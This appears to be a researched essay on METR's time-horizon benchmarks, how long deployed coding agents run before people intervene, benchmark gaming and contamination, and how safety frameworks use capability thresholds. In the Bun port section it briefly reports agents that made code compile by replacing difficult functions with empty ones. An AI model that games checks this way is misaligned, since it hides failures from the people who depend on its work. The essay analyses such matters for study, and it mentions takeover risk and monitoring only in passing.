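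Such self-reports may be far too high. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 software developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR's study of Anthropic also found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But that figure comes from benchmark scores, so it can't show whether benchmark progress carries over to other work.

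### Which inferences hold

The safest use of time horizons is to judge which of two models is better. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks may support a ranking but can't show how many times better one model is. METR's horizons support a ranking only when the difference between the models is larger than the measurement error. That ranking applies mainly to software work that someone can check, so a model that is better at debugging may be no better at choosing a research direction.

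Kwa defends the trend more strongly. He still stands by the original estimate that time horizons double every six to seven months on software and research tasks, and by the forecast that agents would reach a one-month horizon around 2030. Later measurements of faster growth would bring that date forward. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are also improving quickly at real research work, though probably more slowly than on the benchmark. The trend is therefore reasonable evidence that agents will soon complete longer software jobs, but not that they will do so on the date the chart implies.

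An agent's time horizon is a poor estimate of the longest job an employer can delegate to it. It is usually an overestimate for jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge or other people, but it can be an underestimate for very well-specified projects. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than one would expect from the agents' measured horizons. An employer deciding whether to delegate a job therefore needs to know how clearly they can specify it and how quickly they can check the result, as well as how long it would take a person.

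## How long do deployed agents run before a person steps in?

Half of all turns in Anthropic's Claude Code end within about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. Yet developers have reported single runs of more than a day, and METR's newest 50% horizons reach about a working week. These figures measure different things, and it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference comes from users' caution and how much from the kind of work they hand over.

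### What the logs record

Product logs provide four measures of autonomy: how long a turn lasts, how often users let the agent act without approval, how often they interrupt it, and how often it stops to ask a question.

Turn length comes closest to the unsupervised stretch, but the two can differ. In the sales-report example, if the agent had ended its turn at each of the user's two checks, the log would contain turns of 10, 8 and 7 minutes. If she had only approved its next action at each check, the log might contain a single turn of 25 minutes, or longer if her reading time was counted. The log also doesn't show whether the user was watching every step or was away.

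Automatic approval shows how much permission a user gave, but not whether she checked the result. She may approve every action automatically and then read all of the agent's code, or approve each action by hand without reading any of it. Counting interruptions misses the corrections she makes after the agent has finished. An agent that asks few questions may understand the job, or may have misunderstood it without noticing.

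Waiting can make an agent's working time look longer than it was. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents chose a research question and wrote a paper. The person set up access to the model, opened a terminal and did nothing else. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft, but one run also spent 6.3 hours waiting because of usage limits, which would have made it look at least 50% longer if counted.

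Turn length can also understate how long an agent works unsupervised. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents ran for tens of hours, but after a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops. The researchers' software therefore restarted the session every hour. Whenever the agent ended its turn, the software sent a message telling it to continue. A log of such a run would show many short turns, although nobody was supervising it.

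When four agents work in parallel for 15 minutes, they do an hour of work in total, but no stretch lasts longer than 15 minutes. Studies also define "turn" differently. *Codified Context* (2026), a study of 283 sessions, reports about six autonomous agent turns for every human prompt, whereas in Anthropic's data a turn covers everything the agent does before it stops.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

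Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 in Claude Code and its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. It could measure turn lengths only in Claude Code, because it can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, changes in who used the product, and for what, could also have caused part of the rise.

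The median turn length can be a poor guide to where an agent spends its time. Suppose an agent runs 99 turns of 45 seconds and one of four hours. The median is 45 seconds, but the four-hour turn accounts for about three quarters of the agent's working time.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for trouble instead of approving each action. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change the setting. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so the comparison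 doesn't show that a typical user's trust doubled.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

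On Anthropic's API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats these percentages as upper limits. However, customers might still review the work later without Anthropic being able to see it.

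Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged whether tasks succeeded, and staff may have learned which tasks to give it.

### What an outside dataset found

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code, so outsiders can use them to partly check Anthropic's account.

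| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | All interactive Claude Code users | Open-source developers who chose to share logs |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | About 42 minutes, with a peak above 45 | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 4.5% |
| Agent's questions | More frequent than interruptions | About 3% of turns, less frequent than interruptions |

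In both sources, most turns are very short and a few last close to an hour. With about 13 prompts per session, a 55-minute turn would occur roughly once in 80 sessions. The sources differ on who stops the work. Baumann and colleagues found it surprising that Claude asked so few questions. The two sources cover different users and classify questions differently, so the disagreement may not reflect a change in the agent.

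The outside data also covers corrections made after a turn. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it, so counting only interruptions would miss most objections. The objection rate was similar in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code users kept, so even those users were checking some of the work.

### Hours per day

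*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, measthe total time each user's agents ran per day in Codex, the company's coding agent. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which is possible only with several agents running at once. These totals don't show how long any agent worked alone, since 71 hours could come from about three agents working around the clock or from 284 separate turns of 15 minutes.

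Running several agents at once was much less common outside OpenAI. During the week studied, nearly 29% of OpenAI employees had at least five agents working at once, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives a much higher figure from OpenAI: more than 60% of users run several Codex tasks at once at some point in a day. Johnston and colleagues counted only turns in separate conversations that overlapped by more than 30 seconds. A looser definition might explain the higher figure, but the two figures are hard to reconcile.

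Time spent using an agent has the same limitation. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but those hours could consist almost entirely of short exchanges.

### The 30-hour and 24-hour runs

Developers' best-known claims concern single long runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the company observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. The announcement names no task, number of runs or method of checking the result. It also quotes a customer on "30+ hours of autonomous coding". *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours* (Crouse, 2025) identifies the customer as Sean Ward, the head of iGent AI. Fortune (2025) adds that the earlier Opus 4 had managed seven hours, and that Sonnet 4.5 had built an entire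 application with "minimal oversight". That phrase presumably means that somebody stepped in at times.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) similarly claims that the model worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. When the model nears the limit of how much text it can hold at once, it condenses the history and continues, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI says the model would fix failing tests and eventually deliver a successful result, but The Decoder points out that OpenAI shared no details of the work. The same announcement advises developers to review the agent's output before using it.

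Both claims show that an agent can keep going for a day, but not how often such runs succeed, because each company chose which runs to mention and didn't say how many had failed. The claims are also weak evidence of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 50% horizon of two to three hours, could easily run for 30 hours if the job consisted of many smaller parts, or if it kept retrying until a test passed.

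### The port of Bun

The most thoroughly documented long run is the conversion of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes the work, which took place from 3 to 14 May. Over those 11 days, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to several copies of Claude. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 copies each, so about 64 agents were running at the peak.

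Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. When he first ran the process on all the files, he had to step in after about two minutes because the agents were undoing one another's work. He had Claude change the instructions and restarted the process. Later, agents made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and he changed the instructions again.

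For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for problems and had Claude adjust the loops. The unsupervised stretches were therefore shorter than that, but Sumner doesn't say how long they were. The agents saved nearly 800 changes between 1 and 4 a.m. on 6 May, when he may well have been asleep, but the record of saved changes doesn't show when he was watching.

The result was checked much more thoroughly than those of the other two runs, because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the port didn't affect. Sumner merged the new version after it passed on all six platforms, and says he skipped or deleted no tests. The tests still missed 19 known faults that the port introduced, all of which have since been fixed. Willison (2026) looked inside the Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is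 good evidence that Anthropic was using the port in its own product.

Still, this is a hand-picked success from a party with a stake in the result. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner used an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic put the port on the programme of one of its developer events. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Nobody has published a count of comparable projects that failed.

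Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, but this doesn't mean Claude has a three-year time horizon, because many people could have translated the files in parallel. Some later repairs were harder to divide up, because a change in one part of the program could break another. But even for these repairs, Sumner designed the process, and the agents could see from the tests what remained to be fixed.

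### Why typical turns are so short

Agents usually work several times faster than people, so comparing the length of their turns directly with time horizons, which are measured in human working time, overstates the gap. An agent working at ten times human speed would do seven hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, more than Claude Opus 4.5's original horizon of nearly five hours. At three times human speed, it would do about two hours. Speed could close much or all of the gap for the longest turns, if the agent was working productively throughout, but not for the median turn, which would contain only seven and a half minutes of human work even at ten times human speed.

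There is good evidence that users mostly choose short tasks. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, the most common specific request was to explain existing code, and routine version control was as common as writing new code. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long a person would need to do the tasks that individual Codex users requested. In May 2026, about 70% of users made at least one request that would take a person an hour or more, up from 35% in December 2025. The share with a request that would take at least eight hours rose from 2% to 26%. But a user who made one large request in a month could still have made hundreds of small ones. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, which suggests that people assign a large job and then ask for small changes.

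The evidence that checking keeps turns short is less direct. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents produced ended up in users' saved work. When agents wrote nearly all of the saved code, an automatic scanner found almost four times as many new security flaws per line as in code people wrote themselves. Users may have chosen different projects for the two ways of working, so the agents may not explain the whole difference. Still, both findings give users a reason to check an agent's work before letting it continue. Neither study measured how long people spend checking, so neither shows how much checking limits autonomy. The Bun port fits the explanation, since a million automatic checks let Sumner supervise far more code than he could have read.

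Trust probably matters too. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This is weak evidence, since new users and product changes would also smooth out any jumps. More convincing evidence is that OpenAI's employees run many more Codex agents at once than outside customers do. Johnston and colleagues argue that a model's ability alone can't explain such differences. Familiarity with the tools, access to company files and ways of reviewing the work may all contribute. Money may also matter, because OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use.

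Some of this caution is sensible. OpenAI itself estimated that agents working without help still failed at more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. A developer could find out how much of the caution is unnecessary by turning on automatic approval for a random group of users, then comparing them with other users on how long their agents ran and how much of the agents' work they kept.

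## Do benchmarks push developers toward longer-running agents?

Developers strongly influence how long agents run, because they train the models, choose default settings for their products and tell customers what to use them for. Critics of benchmarks suspect that published scores affect these decisions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes the general argument that laboratories gain praise, downloads and public trust when they beat the best previous score, and that benchmarks therefore determine which kinds of system developers build. *Reality Check* (2025) claims more cautiously that benchmarks can influence research priorities and investment, but neither paper measures the effect.

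For time horizons, the claim holds only if METR's chart changes what developers do and those changes make agents run for longer or with less supervision. Changing what developers do wouldn't necessarily have that effect, because a higher horizon only requires an agent to succeed at tasks that take people longer. In the sales-report example, a better agent might finish the four-hour job in 12 minutes instead of 25.

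If developers changed their training or products soon after a benchmark appeared, that would be weak evidence that the benchmark influenced them. The evidence would be stronger if developers gave the benchmark as their reason. The strongest evidence would be an effect that customer demand can't explain, since customers want agents that finish long jobs regardless of benchmarks. For example, agents might improve quickly at the kinds of task in METR's suite but not at equally valuable work that METR doesn't test.

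### Competing on a published number

In an April 2026 report that The Indian Express reprinted, the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". He added that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips to try to keep the chart's line rising. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told him that METR's evaluations had been "hugely influential" and had reached people far outside the Silicon Valley AI community.

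Roose's report is good evidence that the industry watches the chart, but he gives no example of a company changing a training run or product because of it. Companies competing to sell coding agents would produce models with longer and longer horizons even if they had never heard of METR. The data centres also train and run every other kind of model.

Companies use benchmarks in their marketing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a research review, describes scores as a way to attract customers and investors and to show that a model beats its competitors. Such marketing is weak evidence about how companies build models, because a company writes its release post after finishing the model and can pick whichever numbers look best. A post that cites METR's figure therefore shows that the figure is useful in publicity, but not that anyone aimed for it during training.

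METR has tried not to encourage a contest between developers. It doesn't publish a leaderboard or colour the models on its chart by company. One METR employee, speaking personally, said that if the effect on developers were large, companies would ask METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and companies would put targets in their roadmaps, such as a 16-hour horizon by a certain quarter. The employee saw no sign of this and concluded that the effect was small.

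These are sensible tests, but outsiders can rarely see contracts or roadmaps, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove much. In the same discussion, a commenter who wrote as an employee of a leading AI company said that the company had its own reasons to care about long tasks and that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with it. One employee may not know every reason for a company's decisions, but this direct statement from the developers' side counts against the claim.

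### From test to training task

A benchmark could also affect agents through training. An automatically graded benchmark task includes instructions, starting files and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, which is everything reinforcement learning requires, so METR warned in a January 2026 note that developers can turn any such task into training material. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* presumes that this use in training is why AI companies pay for better benchmarks and write their own.

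METR keeps most of its tasks private, but the descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, so a developer could have similar tasks made. Whether any developer has done this to raise its models' time horizons is unknown. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin claims that leading developers are "aggressively fine-tuning" for the other benchmarks whose results researchers have converted into time horizons, but he gives no evidence there.

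Developers' priorities may also influence what benchmarks measure. In the AXRP interview, Rein said METR tests software tasks partly because developers were already focusing on software. If METR chose tasks that developers were already trying to automate, scores would rise even if no developer looked at them.

The chart might still have reinforced a choice developers had already made. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites research arguing that when one benchmark dominates a field, it favours methods that already suit its peculiarities. By this account, developers would have worked on long software tasks anyway, but the chart made progress on them more visible than progress on, say, working well with a supervisor.

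METR's tasks have no user to answer questions, so an agent gains nothing by stopping to ask one. Heavy training on similar tasks could therefore also teach agents to guess and continue, which would directly lengthen the time they work unsupervised. The data from deployed agents doesn't settle whether this has happened, because neither Anthropic nor Baumann and colleagues compared models with more and less of this training.

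### Two benchmarks that affected developers

The clearest evidence that a benchmark can change developers' behaviour comes from Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which became the usual way to compare chatbots.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

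Choosing the best score from many versions raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If each version's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. As they increased its share of the training data from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because the experiment was controlled, it is good evidence that such data raises scores on that kind of test. It doesn't show how many companies trained on the data to raise their scores.

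Customer demand for better chatbots doesn't easily explain why a company would test 27 versions on one public leaderboard. But some of the tests may have been ordinary product research, and Singh and colleagues agree that private testing has legitimate uses. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the organisers about its treatment.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026. By then, developers routinely reported their scores on it when they released leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the remaining tasks were limiting progress.

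OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If working solutions failed all of these, an agent that fixed every other bug would score about 84%, so much of the remaining competition was over tasks that agents could hardly pass by fixing the bug correctly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates the benchmark as flawed.

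The audit also found that models had seen solutions during training. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash among these models. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

Developers may not have trained on the answers deliberately. The bugs come from public software projects, so the fixes could have entered the training data along with millions of other files. The case shows that a score can keep rising after it has stopped measuring progress, and that developers will continue to report it for a while. It is weaker evidence on whether the benchmark changed what they built.

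### Goodhart's law and time horizons

Singh and colleagues use Goodhart's law to explain the Arena's troubles. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people find ways to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

METR's results are harder to game than the Arena's rankings were. METR mostly publishes results for models that companies have already released, so a developer can't enter 27 versions and show only the best. Its private tasks are also harder to memorise than public bug fixes. But a developer can still train on similar tasks, and because the suite has so few long tasks, a small improvement can change a model's measured time horizon considerably.

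The effect on METR's trend depends on whether this advantage grows. If training on similar tasks doubled every model's horizon once, the line would move up but keep its slope. If instead general ability doubled horizons every seven months, and increasingly specialised training added a doubling every 14 months on METR's tasks alone, the measured horizon would double every 4.7 months, while horizons on other work would still double every seven. Naam claims to see this kind of widening gap in OpenAI's data, though changes in what researchers delegate could also produce it.

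Gaming the benchmark would also do little to lengthen real deployments, because users have no reason to leave an agent alone for longer if it has learned only the peculiarities of METR's tasks. The benchmark can push deployments toward longer runs only if the training that raises scores also makes agents better at customers' work. Some critics worry that developers' scores overstate what their agents can do, while others worry that the pursuit of higher scores speeds up AI progress. Both can be partly right, but the more the gains in score overstate real improvement, the less they can contribute to longer deployments.

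### The trend as an investment plan

Investors can influence what developers build even if no developer cares about benchmark scores. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, an essay that calls the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Citing METR's seven-month doubling time, it predicts that agents will "work reliably" on tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. It tells founders that the ambitious version of their roadmap is now realistic.

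These dates roughly follow from the essay's estimate that agents could then work reliably for 30 minutes. Four doublings from there give eight hours and, at seven months each, take until about May 2028. Starting from METR's 50% horizon would have given much earlier dates, because Claude Opus 4.5's was already nearly five hours and would have reached eight by mid-2026. So Sequoia's "reliably" seems closer to METR's 80% horizon, at which an agent still fails one time in five, which few employers would call reliable.

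Sequoia thanks several people from leading AI companies for reading drafts of its essay, so the firm and the developers evidently talk. The essay is the best documented case of an investor using METR's trend as a planning assumption, but it doesn't show that the trend led Sequoia to fund a company it would otherwise have turned down.

The evidence that benchmarks move the stock market is weaker. The Sky News report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026) says that markets move on small changes in AI assessments, but names no share or date. Roose thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's chart was holding up the global stock market. Investors can also see AI companies' sales and try their products, and neither report separates the chart's influence from these other influences.

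*Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, argues that METR's chart may help cause the trend it describes, even if no company trains on the tasks. It compares the chart to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in a 1992 talk that the law was really about human activity and what people are allowed to believe. Gordon Moore, who made the prediction, said in 2000 that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to this rate, so all of them invested enough to match it.

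The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. A chip manufacturer depends on many suppliers that must prepare new machines and materials years ahead, so a shared timetable helps all of them. Nobody knows what a developer would have to order today to get a 40-hour horizon next year. Data centres are the main exception, because companies must plan them well in advance, and an investor who trusts the trend may pay for a larger one.

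In a comment below the essay, a reader objected that METR published the chart on 19 March 2025, too late to have influenced any of the models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reader also thought the trend was more like a physical law, since it reflects how computing power and better training methods improve models. In the AXRP interview, Rein gave a more economic explanation, that the trend results from companies competing to train better models with growing resources. If so, a change in investors' expectations could change the trend.

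Scenario writers may do more than investors to publicize the trend. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, used horizon length as the main input to its forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. The scenario's readers included the US Vice President. Witkin's critique notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later called METR's suite the best benchmark available.

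Such forecasts depend on assumptions as well as on the chart. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's January note that the AI Futures model is very sensitive to how much each doubling speeds up the next, and that there is little data on this. Changing that one assumption can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A developer or investor who plans for 2028 is therefore relying on the scenario writers' judgment as well as on METR's measurements.

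### Delegating by the hour

Employers already pay for work by the hour, so they can easily mistake a benchmark result in hours for an amount of work they can hand over to an agent. Roose, for example, writes that what people really wanted to know about agents was "how long they could work before getting stuck". That phrase describes how long an agent runs, whereas METR uses the time a human expert needs, as Roose correctly explains later.

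Sequoia's essay mixes the two quantities more thoroughly. Its main example is a recruiting agent that runs for 31 minutes to find a candidate. Later, the essay estimates that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes and extends this figure to a day and a century of human work. The essay doesn't give the time a person would need for the recruiting search, which might be a day or more, so a founder who reads both figures could easily think that the agent was working at the limit of its ability.

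METR's own wording has probably contributed. Its launch post described tasks that models "can complete autonomously with 50% reliability" and predicted agents that could independently do software tasks that take people days or weeks. This wording is accurate if readers remember the definition, but "autonomously" and "independently" suggest an agent that nobody needs to watch. METR later warned that people can't simply delegate every task shorter than an agent's horizon.

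There is no good data on whether buyers delegate by the hour. Most seem not to, since the typical turn in the Claude Code logs is so short. Companies might also have described agents in hours without METR, because customers understand hours better than percentages on a coding test. A survey experiment could measure the effect of the wording. Researchers would tell one random group of managers that an agent has a four-hour time horizon, and another that it passes about half of the four-hour tasks and three quarters of the one-hour tasks. Both groups would decide which jobs to delegate and how often to check them. If the first group delegated longer jobs or checked them less often, the difference would be due to the wording.

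### Long-running agents without a chart

Developers would have strong reasons to build long-running agents even if METR had never published anything. A customer can save more time by handing over a whole project than a single function, and developers want agents for their own research. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a large part of their teams to keep their coding agents, so the company would probably work to improve them even without METR's chart.

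The timing also counts against a large effect. Rein says that METR's first version of the chart, from December 2024, covered only that year's models and showed horizons doubling every four months. METR later added older models, which produced the slower seven-month trend. So the faster growth had begun before the chart was public. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was only slightly shorter, at 3.6 months. But a modest speedup from publication could easily go unnoticed in measurements this rough, and so could an effect that kept the rate from falling.

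A commenter in the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* suggests that developers already have many internal benchmarks, so a public one mostly informs people outside those companies. Developers can run their internal tests throughout training, whereas METR's figure usually comes after the model is finished. If a benchmark does guide developers toward longer tasks, it may well be an internal one that outsiders never see.

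The claims of 24-hour and 30-hour runs are harder to interpret. METR gives no credit for a long run, so a company that cared mainly about its METR horizon would have little reason to advertise one. This suggests that customers' interest in long runs is independent of the benchmark. But METR's chart had already made it popular to describe agents in hours, and marketing departments may have adopted the unit without METR's definition of it. We can't tell from the announcements which explanation is right.

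### Why METR publishes, and what its critics reply

METR argued in its launch post that forecasts of AI abilities help people understand powerful AI and prepare for it. Its staff told Roose that they weren't hoping for any particular result and wanted to find out what was happening in time for policymakers and the public to make good decisions. METR gets most of its money from philanthropies. AI companies give it free use of their models but no money.

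METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gave another reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She said the gap between the systems AI companies have internally and those anyone has meaningfully overseen shouldn't grow without limit. She thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI takeover to get the benefits of AI sooner. They would need to know roughly how capable the systems are before they could refuse.

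The METR employee who proposed the tests of a large effect also argued that publication mainly narrows the gap between what companies and the public know. Companies already believe that AI could soon automate AI research and are openly working toward it, while most of the public doesn't believe it. Everyone else therefore learns a lot from a chart that contains little new information for companies. Some defenders add that early investment in agents uses up the easy improvements, so progress will be slower later, when agents are more dangerous. That may be true, but it is speculative, since early successes could also attract more money.

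The critics in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, a forum debate about whether such benchmarks do more good than harm, object that benchmarks give competing companies a clear target, better tools for measuring progress and a way to attract investment. One participant also doubts that a benchmark result will ever cause real alarm, and expects that only a visible accident or a sudden change in what AI can do would.

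*Measuring is not enough anymore* challenges METR's claim about who benefits. It argues that people who use AI every day already know roughly what it can do, whereas an investor can act on a precise trend immediately. The essay concedes that governments also seem to use the chart and may act in their citizens' interest. It still argues for measurements that favour a particular kind of progress, such as tests of how easily people can monitor an AI system, because developers who compete on them make their systems safer.

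The last point seems right, however strong the chart's influence has been. If developers compete on published numbers, evaluators should publish numbers worth competing on. But governments can't use a monitoring test to estimate how soon agents might take over weeks of research, and evaluators also use capability measurements to set thresholds that restrict a model's release. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the chart has changed investors' decisions more than governments', and neither has measured that.

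### How to test the claim

No published study appears to identify a causal effect of time-horizon benchmarks on how long agents run. Singh and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on a different benchmark, but it measures how training data affects a score and does not test how developers respond to scores.

An easy first test is to check how markets responded when METR revised its own estimates. The March 2026 correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although the models hadn't changed. If investors react to the number itself, the shares of chip and data-centre companies might have fallen slightly when the correction appeared. A drop would be good evidence of an effect on markets, provided there was no other important news that day. The lack of a drop would be little evidence against one, since 20% is small compared with METR's error bars and many investors may not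 have noticed the correction.

A randomised experiment could test how benchmarks affect developers. An evaluator would write 40 new families of long tasks and match them in 20 pairs by field, the time humans need and current agents' success rates. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which family to publicise, with descriptions, example tasks and a chart of each company's results. The other family would stay secret. A year later, the evaluator would test new models on unseen tasks from both families in each pair.

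Customer demand and general progress should raise agents' success equally, on average, on the publicised and secret families. Suppose success rises from 20% to 50% on the publicised families and from 20% to 40% on the secret ones. Publicity would then account for 10 percentage points of the 30-point gain on the publicised families, and everything else for 20. If the difference within a pair typically varies by 20 points, 20 pairs would give a margin of error of about nine points, barely small enough to detect the effect. Eighty pairs would halve the margin.

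The evaluator would need access to the companies' logs to find out whether deployed agents also run longer. It could then check whether unsupervised stretches grew faster for the publicised kinds of work than for the secret ones. If success rates rose but the stretches stayed the same length, the benchmark would have influenced training but not deployment.

The experiment would probably underestimate the effect, because skills that agents learn for the publicised tasks may also help with the secret ones. Developers might also see the secret tasks when the evaluator runs them on the developers' servers, so they would have to agree not to keep records. To avoid speeding up dangerous abilities, the evaluator could choose harmless fields such as bookkeeping, though developers may care less about those than about software. Even a perfect version couldn't measure the effect on investment, because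 the money the chart attracts pays for models that improve at both kinds of task.

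## Do benchmark results also hold deployments back?

A test result can also delay or restrict a model if the developer has promised what it will do once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The leading developers make such promises in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

A framework sets capability thresholds, which describe in words what a dangerous model could do. The developer tests each new model, and senior staff decide whether it has crossed a threshold. If they decide that it has, or can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring or limits on who can use the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership review the results, so a high score doesn't automatically lead to new safeguards.

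OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, defines two thresholds for hacking ability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Neither definition mentions hours of human work, so a time horizon alone can't show that a model has crossed either threshold.

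### What a failed test can show

Failing a test can rule out an ability if every model with that ability would pass. For a pass to show that a model has the ability, models without it would have to fail. Hacking challenges rarely meet this second condition, because their targets are simpler than real ones.

OpenAI uses three benchmarks to check whether a model reaches the High level: professional-level CTF challenges, CVE-Bench and its own cyber ranges. It calls their pass marks "canary thresholds" and treats passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, so a model that fails one is probably below that level. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, was probably below High.

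A saturated benchmark can no longer be used this way. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time. If only 10% of models without the ability pass, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If 90% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the chance to only 31%, and the failures that could have reassured the evaluators are rare. Unless they have a harder test or direct proof of the ability, they then have to add safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them.

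When developers use a benchmark to rule out an ability, errors that inflate scores are safer than errors that lower them. OpenAI counts a cyber-range scenario as passed if one of 16 attempts succeeds, so an agent with a 5% chance per attempt would pass 56% of the time. The company also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a biology threshold. A weak scaffold or a tight token budget is more dangerous because it can make a capable model look safe.

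### GPT-5.3-Codex

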